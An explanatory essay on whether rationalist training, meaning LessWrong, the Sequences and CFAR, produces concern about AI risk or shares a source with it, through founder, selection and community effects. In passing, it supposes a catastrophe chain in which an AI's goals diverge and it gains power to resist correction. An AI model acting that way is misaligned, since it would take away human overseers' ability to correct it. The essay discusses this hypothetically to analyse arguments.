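# Does rationality training cause concern about AI, or do the two share a source?

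## What the question is and how the link could arise

The rationalist community is a loose movement of people who try to reason more accurately and act more effectively, using probability theory and the psychology of human error. It formed in the late 2000s around a few blogs, chiefly LessWrong, and first became prominent in the San Francisco Bay Area. Its members worry about artificial intelligence (AI) more than most people do. Ozy Brennan, a member, writes in *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* that many rationalists expect artificial general intelligence (a system able to do roughly any intellectual work a person can) very soon. Brennan adds that many also expect it to lead to human extinction unless people make a heroic effort to prevent that.

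One possible explanation is that learning to reason well leads people to conclude that AI is dangerous. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI researcher whose essays drew the community together, made a general version of this argument in *Rationality: Common Interest of Many Causes* (2009). He wrote that many causes benefit when rationality spreads because "it takes a little more rationality than usual" to see the case for them. He gave atheism and marijuana legalization as examples, and called his own AI institute an unusually extreme case. He did not expect everyone he taught to take up his project, and he said that this was fine.

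If better reasoning produced the worry about AI, then the worry of so many trained people is some evidence that AI is dangerous. But Yudkowsky was already worried when he wrote the essays, and many readers may have been worried, or close to it, when they found him. In that case, readers might have copied his opinion or formed their own without the essays, and their worry wouldn't show that better reasoning leads to concern about AI. The opinion could still be correct, since true beliefs can spread for poor reasons.

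### The people, the texts and the organisations

Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, when he was twenty. He wanted to build a superhuman AI and did not yet think it could be dangerous. *The final book of rationality* (2018), a blog summary of the last part of his collected essays, dates his change of mind to 2001, though he still wanted to start programming immediately. The institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013.

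Around 2001 Yudkowsky also started SL4, a mailing list for transhumanists, people who hope to use technology to go beyond the limits of human biology. According to LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong*, the reasoning he met there frustrated him, and he eventually turned to teaching the skills he thought AI safety research required. In November 2006 he and the economist Robin Hanson became the main writers of a group blog, Overcoming Bias. Most of the Sequences, the essays on reasoning that Yudkowsky wrote between 2006 and 2009, appeared there. In February 2009 he used them to seed a new site, LessWrong, where other people could also post. Some of its users came from SL4.

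The essays ran to about a million words, according to Tom Chivers, who wrote a book about the rationalists and discussed the series in UnHerd. In 2015 MIRI published an edited version of about 600,000 words as *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*. Between 2010 and 2015 Yudkowsky also serialised *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel in which Harry has a scientific education and uses experiments and probability to investigate magic.

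The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) opened in 2012 and teaches reasoning techniques at workshops. According to Brennan, its staff mostly tried new techniques on outside volunteers for about an hour each, and kept those that seemed to leave workshop participants happier and better off. LessWrong declined during 2015 and 2016. Ruben Bloom recounts in *A Brief History of LessWrong* (2019) that a team under Oliver Habryka relaunched it in 2017, so people who arrived in 2010 found a somewhat different site from those who arrived in 2020.

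Yudkowsky began worrying about AI roughly five years before the Sequences, so they cannot have caused his worry, though his own habits of reasoning may have. If so, he would be both an early case of good reasoning leading to concern and the source of everyone else's concern.

### What the training bundles together

Rationality training means reading rationalist writing, mainly on LessWrong, or attending workshops meant to improve reasoning, mainly CFAR's. It exposes people to several things at once.

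Rationality training is partly a set of skills. LessWrong's summaries of *Rationality: From AI to Zombies* cover the planning fallacy, the habit of planning as if everything will go as expected, which leaves people with results worse than their own worst case. They also cover experiments in which people overestimated how well others understood them. Neither lesson is about AI. If learning such things changes what a person believes about AI, the change is a skill effect. For example, a reader who learns to notice when she is dismissing an idea only because it sounds like science fiction might later take a newspaper article about AI more seriously than she otherwise would have. A skill effect could also make her take it less seriously, if she learned to distrust long chains of speculative argument.

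The training also contains arguments about AI. If those arguments change a person's beliefs, the change is a content effect, and it can happen without the person reasoning any better. A lecture or book making the same arguments could produce the same change.

Concern about AI could also come from the rationalist community, with its forum, workshops, friendships and shared houses. A community effect is a change in someone's belief about AI risk that comes from trusting people who hold the belief, or from belonging with them. Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher whom Brennan interviewed about groups in the community that went badly wrong, said that rationalists "outsource their thinking to others, but not to the typical authorities." If she is right about even a minority, some of the worry about AI comes from deference to other people.

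Skill and content are harder to separate in the texts than in the definitions. Yudkowsky once wanted to use an analogy about AI utility functions (a utility function is a numerical statement of what a system is trying to achieve). He decided he had to explain other things first, and over the following month, according to Chivers in UnHerd, he wrote roughly two dozen posts on evolution by natural selection. A reader of those posts learns some biology and perhaps some better habits of explanation. She also learns that a process can produce highly effective designs without anything like a human mind behind it. That idea is a premise in many arguments for worrying about AI, and it isn't obvious whether learning it counts as gaining a skill or absorbing content.

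### What AI-risk belief can mean

AI-risk belief is the belief that advanced AI has a substantial chance of causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. How large a chance counts as substantial is open to dispute. Researchers and members of the community often measure something other than this belief.

Some surveys have people rank dangers, which doesn't measure how worried they are about each one. Someone who gives AI a 20% chance of ending humanity and engineered pandemics 25% will rank AI second, even though she is far more afraid of it than someone who ranks it first because he gives it 3% and everything else less than 1%. In *2011 Survey Results*, which covers 1,090 respondents from LessWrong, more people picked an engineered pandemic than AI as the risk they feared most, but respondents could still have been very worried about AI.

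Career choice is a third measure, and probably the least direct measure of the belief itself. Brennan describes how hard it is to care about being a nurse or a novelist if humanity is about to go extinct, and says that many people who feel this way lack the skills for technical or policy work on AI. Counting the people who work on AI safety would miss them, and would include people who took the job because it was interesting and their friends worked there. A community could easily affect careers more than probability estimates, because it can offer someone a job and a place to live without giving them a reason to think AI is dangerous.

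### Confounds, selection and founder effects

A confound is a common cause that makes two things occur together even though neither causes the other. A teenager who loves science fiction and mathematics may be more likely both to enjoy LessWrong and to worry about intelligent machines. In a survey, LessWrong readers would then report more worry than other people, even if reading the site had never changed anyone's mind.

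Selection at entry matters most here. People already inclined to believe in AI risk are more likely to take up the training. Selection also happens at exit, when people who reject the belief are more likely to leave, so a larger share of those who remain hold it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people join a forum and 30 of them worry about AI. Over two years, 5 of the worried members and 50 of the others leave. The forum now has 45 members, 25 of them worried, so the worried share has risen from 30% to 56% even though nobody changed their mind.

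*But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?*, an essay shared on LessWrong, describes a related pattern. When people work through a long argument for an unusual claim, the unconvinced drop out at various steps. The believers who reach the end feel secure because nearly everyone who has studied the whole argument agrees with it, but they would feel equally secure if the claim were false.

The term "founder effect" comes from population genetics. When a few individuals start a new population, they carry only part of the genetic variety of the population they left, and a rare variant that one of them happens to have can become common among the descendants. Ernst Mayr gave the first full account in 1942. For example, a small group of British colonists settled the Atlantic island of Tristan da Cunha around 1814, and one of the early colonists apparently carried a rare variant for retinitis pigmentosa,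 a disease that causes progressive blindness. When researchers tested 232 islanders in 1961, four had the disease, or 1 in 58, compared with about 1 in 4,000 worldwide. The variant was common because of who settled the island, not because conditions there favoured it.

A founder effect occurs in a community when traits that the first members happened to have persist through the group's texts, norms and recruitment. The idea has a history in mathematical modelling. *Stochasticity in cultural evolution* recounts how Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman took a standard model of genetic drift, which is random change in how common a variant is, and applied it to cultural traits. Their version allowed for one teacher passing a trait to many pupils, and an author with thousands of readers is an extreme case of this.

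The analogy is limited because people can change their minds. Genes pass from parents to offspring at conception, whereas social learning continues throughout life and draws on many different individuals (Whitehead, Laland and colleagues, 2019, *The reach of gene–culture coevolution in animals*). Unlike an islander with an inherited variant, a reader of the Sequences can read a critic the next day and drop the whole thing, and Yudkowsky himself gave up his early confidence in AI. So a belief needs something to sustain it. One candidate is conformity, a disproportionate tendency to adopt whatever is most common, which Whitehead and colleagues note helps keep foraging traditions stable among great tits. *Signatures of selection with cultural interference* adds the tendency to copy people with prestige. The analogy is also loose because the colonist's variant had nothing to do with the voyage,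 while worry about AI was a large part of why Yudkowsky started teaching.

### Three explanations and their diagrams

The skill explanation is that the training improves reasoning, and people who reason better see that AI is dangerous. The transmission explanation is that the founders built their own conclusion about AI into the texts and the community, and newcomers pick it up from both. The selection explanation is that people who already agreed with that conclusion, or were about to, joined and stayed.

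Each of these explanations corresponds to a causal diagram, with an arrow from each cause to its effect. In the diagram for the skill explanation, one arrow runs from the training to better reasoning, and another from better reasoning to AI-risk belief. If the training does not improve reasoning, the skill explanation fails.

The diagram for transmission starts earlier, with the founders' belief in AI risk. Arrows run from that belief to the arguments in the texts and to the people a newcomer meets, and from both of those to the newcomer's belief. The training may also improve reasoning, but no arrow runs from better reasoning to the belief. In this diagram, the training and the readers' worry share a source, which is the founders' worry. The training is still a cause of the individual reader's worry, because she would have worried less without it.

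For selection, the confounder is the person's earlier inclination, which might be a taste for technology or an existing worry about AI. Arrows run from it to the training and to the belief, with no arrow between those two. Selection at exit adds an arrow from the belief to staying in the community, and a survey that recruits on LessWrong will mostly reach people who stayed.

These links can all exist together. A physics student with a taste for futurism might find LessWrong (selection), learn to think in probabilities (skill), read an argument about AI (content) and make friends who work on the problem (community). Her worry may owe something to each, and it may be impossible to divide it into shares. If the argument convinces only people who have learned to follow it, removing either the skill or the argument removes the entire effect. The founder effect also involves more than one of these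 routes, because a founder's belief can persist through what he writes and whom he recruits. Some of LessWrong's readers came from SL4 and were already interested in these subjects.

### What each would look like in one person

The explanations imply different patterns of change in the same people over time. The table shows the pattern to expect if each effect acted alone, assuming that the skill effect runs in the direction the skill explanation requires.

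| | Before the training | During it | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill effect | No more worried than similar people | Worry rises as reasoning improves, even in lessons that never mention AI | Worry lasts while the skill lasts, and shifts with new evidence |
| Content effect | No more worried than similar people | Worry rises when the person reaches the arguments about AI | Worry lasts while the arguments still convince, inside the group or outside it |
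| Community effect | No more worried than similar people | Worry rises with time spent among worried people | Worry fades when the person leaves, or follows respected members if they change their minds |
| Selection at entry | Already worried, or inclined that way | Little change that the training causes | Little change |
| Selection at exit | A mixture of views | Individuals stay as they were, but doubters leave and the average rises | People who left are as doubtful as when they came |

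A rise in worry during the training could still reflect selection at entry. Some people arrive inclined toward concern but without a settled view, and they might have reached the same view in the same years without LessWrong. Outside events can also increase worry. Someone who read the Sequences from 2021 to 2023 lived through the release of ChatGPT, and so did her friends who never read them. The most informative comparison is between people who took the training and people who resembled them at the start but did not take it.

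## The view that better reasoning leads people to worry about AI

Supporters of the skill explanation can name mistakes that make people underrate the danger from AI, and lessons that correct them. Much of their material is in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (2008), a book chapter in which Yudkowsky applied the psychology of error to the risk of human extinction. His draft dates from August 2006, about three months before he began writing the Sequences. The chapter is mostly about extinction in general, but he wrote a companion chapter on AI for the same book and advised readers to read the one on biases first.

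### Four skills and the obstacles they remove

People find it hard to care in proportion to the size of a loss, a bias psychologists call scope neglect. In one experiment that Yudkowsky describes, researchers asked three groups how much extra tax they would pay to save birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. Someone who has learned to correct for scope neglect will treat eight billion deaths as far worse than a million, even though the larger number doesn't feel much worse.

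Correcting for scope neglect makes a person care more about any given chance of extinction, but it gives her no reason to think the chance is higher. It applies equally to pandemics, asteroids and nuclear war. So it may better explain why people with rationality training give money to AI safety than why they believe AI is dangerous.

A second skill is resisting the absurdity heuristic, the habit of judging a claim improbable because it sounds strange. Yudkowsky attributes this habit partly to people judging how likely something is by how easily they can recall an example. People who live on flood plains treat the worst recent flood as the limit of what a flood can do. Nobody remembers a human extinction, and most people's closest memory of dangerous AI comes from a film. Yudkowsky complains that journalists cite the Terminator films as if they were documentaries. He also recalls that the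 physicist Enrico Fermi answered "Nuts!" when Leo Szilard proposed using a fission chain reaction to build nuclear weapons.

A reader trained in rationality should set aside a claim about AI's resemblance to a film and examine the argument for it. This gives her one less reason to dismiss the claim, but she still needs a reason to accept it, because plenty of claims that sound absurd are false.

People who expect superhuman AI may still assume that it will be kind, because they picture something like a very clever person. Yudkowsky uses genetics to explain this mistake. If a complex organ needed ten genes, and half the population carried each of them independently, only one individual in 1,024 would have all ten, and the organ would almost never work. Complex organs, including the brain, therefore depend on genes that nearly every member of a species has. As a result, all the people anyone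 has ever met share the same basic mental machinery, and it is easy to forget that the machinery is there. An AI built in some other way need not have it.

*Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, an online supplement to a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, gives a recent version of the argument. It argues that an advanced AI would probably be indifferent to people and might kill them as a side effect of pursuing something else. This lesson also removes some reasons for fear, since an AI without human kindness may lack human spite too. The lesson is close to an argument about AI, so a reader who finds it convincing may be showing a content effect.

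The last skill is acting on probabilities when other people are waiting for certainty. In one experiment, psychologists let smoke seep under the door of a room. Of the people sitting there alone, 75% left to report it, compared with 10% of those sitting with two actors who ignored it. Yudkowsky suggests that people who hear about an extinction risk similarly see that everyone around them is calm and conclude that there is no emergency. Someone who thinks in probabilities would ask how likely a fire is and how much effort it would take to check. Yudkowsky took a similar view of humility in an early essay, which, according to LessWrong Wiki's *Article summaries*, advised using it "to justify further action, not as an excuse for laziness."

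Even if the training teaches all of this, scope sensitivity and a willingness to act on probabilities mainly affect what a person does about a risk she already accepts. Any change in how likely she thinks the risk is would have to come mostly from resisting the absurdity heuristic and not picturing AI as a person.

### Yudkowsky's own change of mind

Yudkowsky was at first enthusiastic about building a superhuman AI. He reasoned that if moral truths existed, a superintelligence would probably discover them, and if none existed, a world in which AI killed everyone would be no worse than the present one. By 2001 he was working on how to give an AI good goals, but only as a contingency plan.

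In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) dates the real break with his earlier views to late 2002, when he looked back at his 1997 proposals and realised what they would have done if anyone had carried them out. He had already acknowledged that AI might go wrong, but he had believed it only as a teenager who skips the seat belt believes in car accidents. In *Beyond the Reach of God*, he traces the error to a reluctance to accept that the future could turn out badly.

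In his chapter on biases, Yudkowsky uses the same history to illustrate the affect heuristic, the tendency to judge risks and benefits by a general good or bad feeling. In one set of experiments, people told that a technology was riskier also came to think it less beneficial, although the information had no bearing on its benefits. Yudkowsky had expected more from AI than from any other technology, and it had given him no anxiety at all. After he worked through the problems in detail, he expected about as much from it as before, but his worries "had inverted," and more powerful technologies now seemed to carry more difficult risks.

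This fits the skill explanation in that Yudkowsky corrected a bias and came to a new conclusion. The order of events fits less well. He ends his account of 2002 with "And that was when my training as a rationalist began", so by his own telling he saw the danger before that training. He credits an insight into optimisation, the process of searching among possible outcomes for ones that meet a goal. A person could learn this idea about how AI would work without becoming any less biased.

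Yudkowsky had been trying to be rational for years before 2002 but still wanted to build AI. He later drew lessons about reasoning from this mistake. One was to admit a huge error all at once, because someone who admits it in small pieces has time to patch up the old plan after each one. So some of what he taught about rationality came out of his worry about AI.

### What a convert can tell

The man who ran LessWrong's 2011 survey gave the most useful account from a reader, during an argument on the site with a sceptic who had read perhaps thirty of the essays in the Sequences. Before reading the Sequences, he wrote, he had put dangerous AI on about the same level as the discovery of psychic powers. They changed his mind, and he now thought there was maybe a 50% chance that AI would seriously damage or destroy civilisation in the next few centuries if nobody put much work into preventing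 it. He said that if an asteroid had the same odds of hitting Earth, he would be running up to people and shaking them. He thought the essays might have helped him notice that the two cases were similar.

The sceptic asked which posts had changed the convert's mind. The convert was surprised that he couldn't find any that obviously would have. He suggested that he may have learned enough rationality to see that he might be wrong, that his worldview may have shifted gradually, or that he may have realised that the person who wrote the essays "was very smart and he believed in it." Learning to question his own view would be a skill effect and trusting a clever author would be a community effect, but he couldn't tell which it was.

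His testimony counts against the idea that every reader arrived already convinced. He started reading before he joined the community, and he says he thought the worry about AI was crazy. One clear case shows that some readers change their minds after reading, but not how common they are.

Converts' reports are much weaker evidence about the cause. Yudkowsky's own chapter gives reasons to doubt them. In experiments, people whose estimates were swayed by an irrelevant number typically denied that it had influenced them. People who know how something turned out also exaggerate how predictable it was, and a convert's memory of what he used to believe may be no more reliable. Conversion stories are also a skewed sample, since someone unmoved by the essays has less to tell. Even a convert who remembered accurately wouldn't know what he would have come to believe if he had never opened the site.

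### How the same skills can reduce worry

A reader of the Sequences also learns to distrust detailed stories about the future. Psychologists once asked a group of professional analysts how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked a second group about a Russian invasion of Poland together with a suspension of relations. The second group gave higher probabilities, although its scenario included the first group's. This error is called the conjunction fallacy, because adding an event to a story can lower its probability but never raise it.

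Suppose that an AI catastrophe requires five things:

1. People build AI far more capable than themselves.
2. Its goals differ from the ones they intended.
3. They fail to correct it in time.
4. It gains enough power to resist them.
5. The result is extinction or something comparable.

A reader might give each step an 80% chance, assuming that the earlier steps have happened. The chance of all five is then 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the conclusion is probably false even though each step is likely. At 60% per step the chance of all five falls to 8%, and at 90% it rises to 59%. The sceptic in the exchange about the Sequences had this effect in mind when he called the case for AI risk "highly specific" and "conjunctive."

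A 33% chance of catastrophe would still be terrifying, so the calculation alone needn't make anyone stop worrying. Defenders of the concern also object that if there are several routes to disaster, multiplying the probabilities of the steps along one of them understates the total risk. Two independent routes with a 33% chance each give about a 55% chance that at least one leads to disaster. Real routes would overlap, though, and if these two shared the first three of their five steps, the total would be about 45%.

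Yudkowsky notes that people overestimate the chance that many likely things will all happen, and underestimate the chance that at least one of many unlikely things will. Seven independent events with a 90% chance each will all happen only 48% of the time. He calls extinction in the next century a disjunctive event, meaning that any one of several causes would be enough. He adds that reassurance can also depend on many things all going right. If AI is safe only because five separate safeguards will all work, anyone reassured by this should multiply the safeguards' chances of working. But his point about disjunction concerns extinction from any cause, and people disagree about whether AI in particular could cause extinction in many separate ways.

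Defenders also object that almost any claim looks unlikely once someone has cut it into enough pieces. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. He gave Trump about a 50% chance at each and arrived at roughly 2%, but Trump won the nomination. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. One mistake is to forget that the later stages would look easier if the earlier ones had already happened.

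Base rates, or how often something has happened in similar cases, are another reason for doubt. People have predicted the end of the world many times and have always been wrong, although nobody would have survived to record a correct prediction. Forecasts about AI have a poor record too. Yudkowsky writes that he once gave a 90% chance that AI would arrive between 2005 and 2025, an estimate that later seemed to him "like complete gibberish." According to *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, he made a dramatic and seemingly overconfident prediction at every stage of his career.

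Lessons about overconfidence can move people in either direction. In one study that Yudkowsky cites, people who gave odds of a million to one or more that they were right were right only 90% of the time. After hearing this, a newcomer who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in a million should probably raise her estimate, and someone who puts it at 99% should probably lower his. If most newcomers start with very low estimates, the training could raise worry on average. But this lesson would take them only to a moderate estimate, and superforecasters, people with excellent records of prediction, tend to put the risk low.

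Another problem is that a large enough loss can dominate a decision however improbable it is, because the expected loss is the probability multiplied by the size of the loss. Phil Goetz raised this in the comments under Yudkowsky's essay on his folly, comparing the case for working on safe AI to Pascal's wager, the argument that any chance of an infinite reward is reason enough to be a Christian. Nick Tarleton replied that Pascal had no good reason to think Christianity more likely than a religion that rewards only non-Christians, and that the case for safe AI didn't share this flaw. Carl Shulman added that if the chance of an AI disaster were low enough, people should work on asteroids, where the risk is easier to measure.

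Yudkowsky distrusts this kind of reasoning as well. He has written that he would sooner question his grasp of rationality than give five dollars to a "Pascal's mugger", a stranger who threatens something unimaginably bad unless he gets paid. So the objection has force against people who think an AI catastrophe is extremely unlikely but want to devote their lives to preventing it anyway, and little against the convert, who put the chance at about half.

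A reader might also use her new skills only on conclusions she dislikes. In a study of students reading about gun control and affirmative action, those who knew more about politics were more biased, because they could raise more objections to arguments they didn't want to accept. Yudkowsky warns that someone who looks for errors selectively becomes "that much stupider" with every new rule of rationality she learns. A reader who already fears AI can accuse doubters of relying on the absurdity heuristic, a reader who doesn't can accuse Yudkowsky of committing the conjunction fallacy, and both would feel that they were applying what they had learned.

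People generally shouldn't expect better reasoning to move their beliefs in a particular direction. If a person knew in advance that thinking carefully would raise her estimate of the danger from AI, she should raise it now. Training can still move a whole population in a predictable direction if most people share the same error. But to show that most people underestimate the danger from AI, supporters of the skill explanation need an estimate of that danger that doesn't rely on the fact that trained people worry.

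### Hanson and Karnofsky

Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky's co-writer on Overcoming Bias, had as much exposure to these lessons as anyone. The two argued about AI there in late 2008, in essays that MIRI later collected as a book. Yudkowsky thought a single AI could improve itself so quickly that it would overtake the rest of the world. Hanson expected progress to spread through the whole economy, as earlier technologies had. In his essay "Test Near, Apply Far", he argued that people should rely on ideas they had already tested on familiar cases.

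Both men partly attributed the disagreement to bias. Hanson pointed out how dramatic the story of an AI takeover is, and Yudkowsky took him to be suggesting that the drama was misleading people. Yudkowsky answered that the story he told himself was about a problem so difficult that his own mistakes would destroy the world unless he overcame them, not about a great battle against an enemy.

In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, posted a long critique of the Singularity Institute on LessWrong and declined to recommend donating to it. He argued that its picture of the future was much more specific, and depended on many more claims all being true, than it seemed. He also thought the institute neglected the difference between an agent, which acts on its own, and a tool, which works out an answer and leaves people to decide what to do, as a map program does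 with a route. He doubted that the institute's staff had good grounds for thinking themselves unusually rational. The sceptic who questioned the convert had already listed Karnofsky and Hanson among the intelligent people who had read the Sequences and disagreed about AI.

In 2016 Karnofsky wrote that he had come to take the risk much more seriously, and Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker he then led, made reducing it a priority. He had also come to believe that no established academic field held the relevant expertise, so academics' lack of alarm was less informative than he had thought.

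Between 2012 and 2016, machine learning advanced quickly, the philosopher Nick Bostrom published a widely read book on the danger of AI, and Karnofsky got to know many people who worked on that danger. A supporter of the skill explanation could say that careful reasoning eventually led Karnofsky to worry about AI, but new evidence, new arguments or new friends could each account for some of the change. Hanson knew the arguments at least as well as Karnofsky did, and in 2023 he was still arguing against them.

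## The view that the teaching passes on its founders' conclusion

Yudkowsky taught rationality partly because he wanted people to help with AI, and he told his readers so. Supporters of the transmission explanation start from this fact. Yudkowsky feared AI and wrote the Sequences to prepare people to follow his reasoning, and many readers came to fear it too.

### Why Yudkowsky wrote the Sequences

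By his own account, Yudkowsky spent several years trying and failing to get other people involved in safe AI. He then went back to explain the basics people needed to follow the advanced arguments. In 2011 he said that people have to know about things like scope neglect before a plan to save the world through AI research can compete with a charity for kittens with rare diseases. He added that the Singularity Institute had grown faster and attracted more interesting people since he began explaining the basics.

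Yudkowsky had described the same decision in *Rationality*, his 2009 essay on the causes that benefit from clearer thinking. After "years of bogging down", he wrote, he had turned to "the job of creating rationalists." Chivers, in UnHerd, presents the essays on bias as background for an argument about AI. In his account, Yudkowsky started blogging in 2006 to explain why other people were wrong about AI. To show that an AI wouldn't think like a person, Yudkowsky had to show that people don't think like ideal reasoners, which meant explaining ideal reasoning and listing the ways people fall short of it.

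Yudkowsky gave his fullest statement of motive in April 2009, in *The End of Sequences*, the post that closed his daily essays. He admitted to "ulterior motives in all this" and hoped that some people who came across rationality would read further and eventually do skilled work for the Singularity Institute. He wrote that readers who didn't care about AI could still help other causes, such as GiveWell or cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them). He called this inclusiveness a pretense, since he had gambled only on the activism that would reach his own cause. But he said he had "faithfully served the integrity of that pretense", because being inclusive also helped his cause.

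The comments underneath show the plan working on a small scale. One reader gave the institute $30 and posted a link so others could donate too. Another asked about groups in Chicago that needed volunteers and was told about summer internships in the Bay Area for people interested in the risks and promise of AI. Neither is a clear case of conversion, because the donor had given before and the volunteer was already looking for groups interested in the singularity, the idea that machines smarter than people will transform the world. A third reader had been following Yudkowsky since SL4.

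Yudkowsky at first kept AI off LessWrong. According to the site's *Topic that must not be named*, he banned discussion of the singularity and artificial general intelligence until the end of April 2009, because he thought his recent writing had dwelt on them too much and he didn't want them to take over a new site. He had also left AI out of an earlier essay on why a rationalist needs something to protect, thinking that mentioning his own cause would damage it. This restraint suggests that he cared about teaching reasoning for its own sake as well. But the ban lasted only about two months, and anyone curious could read his older essays on AI at Overcoming Bias.

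Yudkowsky's preface to his 2015 book *Rationality* doesn't mention AI. He says he wrote the essays to help people "solve big, difficult, important problems" and chose abstract, impressive-sounding examples. He regrets this, because people master skills by practising them, and distant problems are harder to practise on than everyday ones. He thinks his largest mistake was not realising that working out how to practise is harder than learning the theory. He still believes the essays helped a surprising number of people. But if he is right about practice, a reader could finish the book remembering its examples well but with little new skill. Any change in her view of AI would then be more likely to come from the book's content than from any new skill.

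### AI as the example in lessons on reasoning

Most of the 333 essays in *Rationality* are not about AI. But the book's abstract lists debates about the future of AI first among the "genuinely difficult puzzles" that test its lessons, ahead of quantum physics and the nature of morality. The book also uses AI as the practice case in lessons that could have used almost anything.

In "The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence", Yudkowsky teaches that a story is not evidence about what would really happen. His example is people who hear about advanced AI and immediately bring up the Terminator films or *The Matrix*. In "Is That Your True Rejection?", he teaches that the reason a person gives for dismissing an idea may not be the real one. His example is people who say they reject his views on superintelligence because he has no PhD. He suspects they would still reject them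 if he got one. That essay also appears in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), a collection of his arguments with Hanson about AI.

"Artificial Addition" is about people who have no theory of arithmetic but try to build a calculator anyway. Some enter one sum after another, while others want to copy the brain circuits people use to add. Yudkowsky advises removing your ignorance instead of looking for a way around it. A reader also comes away thinking that AI researchers resemble the people trying to build the calculator.

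All of this is good advice, and a reader could apply it to medicine or politics. But in each essay, the person making the mistake has dismissed or misunderstood Yudkowsky's ideas about AI, or tried to build AI without understanding it. Nobody makes the mistake of fearing AI too much. The Terminator films presumably frighten some people and make the subject seem silly to others, so the lesson on fiction could easily have used a frightened filmgoer as its example. That would have taught the same skill but pushed the reader's opinion in the opposite direction. Even in the essays about his own errors, which *The final book of rationality* groups under his "coming of age", Yudkowsky corrects an enthusiasm for AI rather than a fear of it.

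One critic on LessWrong thought the early lessons, on using words and changing one's mind, worked well on their own. The critic believed Yudkowsky had then stretched his ideas to cover ethics, decision theory and the philosophy of mind in order to interest people in safe AI. If so, a teacher could remove the AI material and keep most of the skills.

People who came to hear about AI also got lessons in reasoning. At the Singularity Institute's 2009 conference, Yudkowsky gave a talk called "Cognitive Biases and Giant Risks", which The New Atlantis (2009) covered live. He began with how irrational people are and went through common errors, including the conjunction fallacy. The magazine's writer found that example ridiculous, arguing that "plausible" doesn't mean "probable."

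### CFAR and the dispute of 2016

CFAR grew out of the Singularity Institute's own projects to teach rationality. Zolayvar (2016) described its historical mission as "cause-neutral", meaning that it would help people reason better without favouring any particular cause. One participant, who strongly supported rationality but was very sceptical of much of MIRI's work on AI, agreed to attend a workshop partly because CFAR was separate from MIRI. The participant added that CFAR might only have been pretending to be separate, since the two shared staff and an office.

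In *CFAR’s new focus, and AI Safety*, published on 3 December 2016, Anna Salamon, one of CFAR's founders, announced a change in its focus. She wrote that CFAR cared a lot about AI safety in particular and would try to improve thinking among the fairly small groups of people working on existential risks (threats to humanity's survival or its long-term future). It would concentrate on AI researchers and students who cared about the problem, effective altruists (people who try to do as much good as they can with their time and money) who were choosing careers, and people who wanted to understand how thinking works.

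Salamon said that she wasn't trying to recruit believers. She thought the field needed better collective reasoning, not more people willing to endorse "AI Safety" or any other "spreadable viewpoint" without the reasoning behind it. She called her approach "Brier-boosting, not Signal-boosting", after the Brier score, which measures the accuracy of probability estimates and is lower when they are more accurate.

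Some supporters disliked the change, and two donors wrote that they had stopped giving or probably would stop. One of them had already suspected CFAR of bias in the causes it pushed. Another reader, who agreed that AI safety was important, feared that participants would feel more pressure to accept the community's consensus about it and would think less for themselves.

A lawyer who had attended an early camp in 2011 warned that if CFAR's staff worked almost entirely with people concerned about AI, and spent their evenings with rationalists who mostly shared the concern, they would be tempted to "discover, promote, and discuss only those methods of reasoning" that made AI seem most important. An instructor might, for example, keep the lessons on scope neglect and drop the ones on base rates. A participant could then reason exactly as she was taught and arrive at the instructor's opinion.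 This would look like a skill effect, although the founders' conclusion had determined which skills she learned.

The lawyer added that nobody could easily check whether the methods worked. People who want to reduce global warming can look up the temperature, but there is no similar measure of progress against AI risk.

Other supporters wanted CFAR to stay neutral because they cared about AI. They thought an explicit focus on AI would put off people who might otherwise come, so they saw neutrality partly as a way to recruit. One reader used the line "Come for the rationality, stay for the x-risk" to sum up CFAR's role in drawing people to the Bay Area.

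Salamon answered on 12 December, in *Further discussion of CFAR’s focus on AI safety*. She promised that CFAR would give students all the information they would want, even if the staff thought some of it misleading or likely to lead them to the wrong conclusion. She also promised that CFAR would introduce students to skilled thinkers, whatever their beliefs. She admitted that she had let down two colleagues who joined in 2012 to build a neutral organisation, and attributed this to poor planning, not deviousness.

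In a comment that month on Zolayvar's page, Salamon said that CFAR should be about "Rationality for its own sake, for the sake of existential risk", and that she hadn't worked out how to say this clearly. Yudkowsky had written something similar in 2009. Both thought they would help their cause most by teaching rationality as something worthwhile in itself. The posts are good evidence of what CFAR's leaders wanted, but whether the workshops changed anyone has to be judged from CFAR's outcome studies. Participants who came before December 2016 had also signed up under a different description from those who came just after.

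CFAR's supporters credit its workshops with a large effect on AI safety. One argued that a Future of Life Institute conference led Elon Musk to pledge $10 million to the field, and that the institute achieved this with help from many volunteers inspired by CFAR and leaders who had attended it. Supporters name two of the institute's founders as alumni, Skype founding engineer Jaan Tallinn and physicist Max Tegmark. But in 2009, about three years before CFAR opened, Tallinn came across Yudkowsky's writing and went to meet him to talk about AI. A CFAR workshop can't have started his concern, though Yudkowsky's writing may have. It is less clear when Tegmark became concerned. Even if the workshops changed neither man's mind, they may have helped both find collaborators.

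### How a community can change a belief

A reader who finds an author reliable on subjects she can check may trust him on a subject she can't. This is often reasonable, and it's how most people decide whether to believe a doctor, but it depends on what she has checked. Suppose she looks up twenty of Yudkowsky's claims about psychology and finds them all accurate. Someone who summarises textbooks well but forecasts badly would probably have got them right too. If good and bad forecasters are equally likely to pass her test, she learns nothing from the result about which kind Yudkowsky is. Carl Shulman warned of a related problem in March 2009: students can come to revere a teacher simply because they only deal with him on subjects where he knows more than they do.

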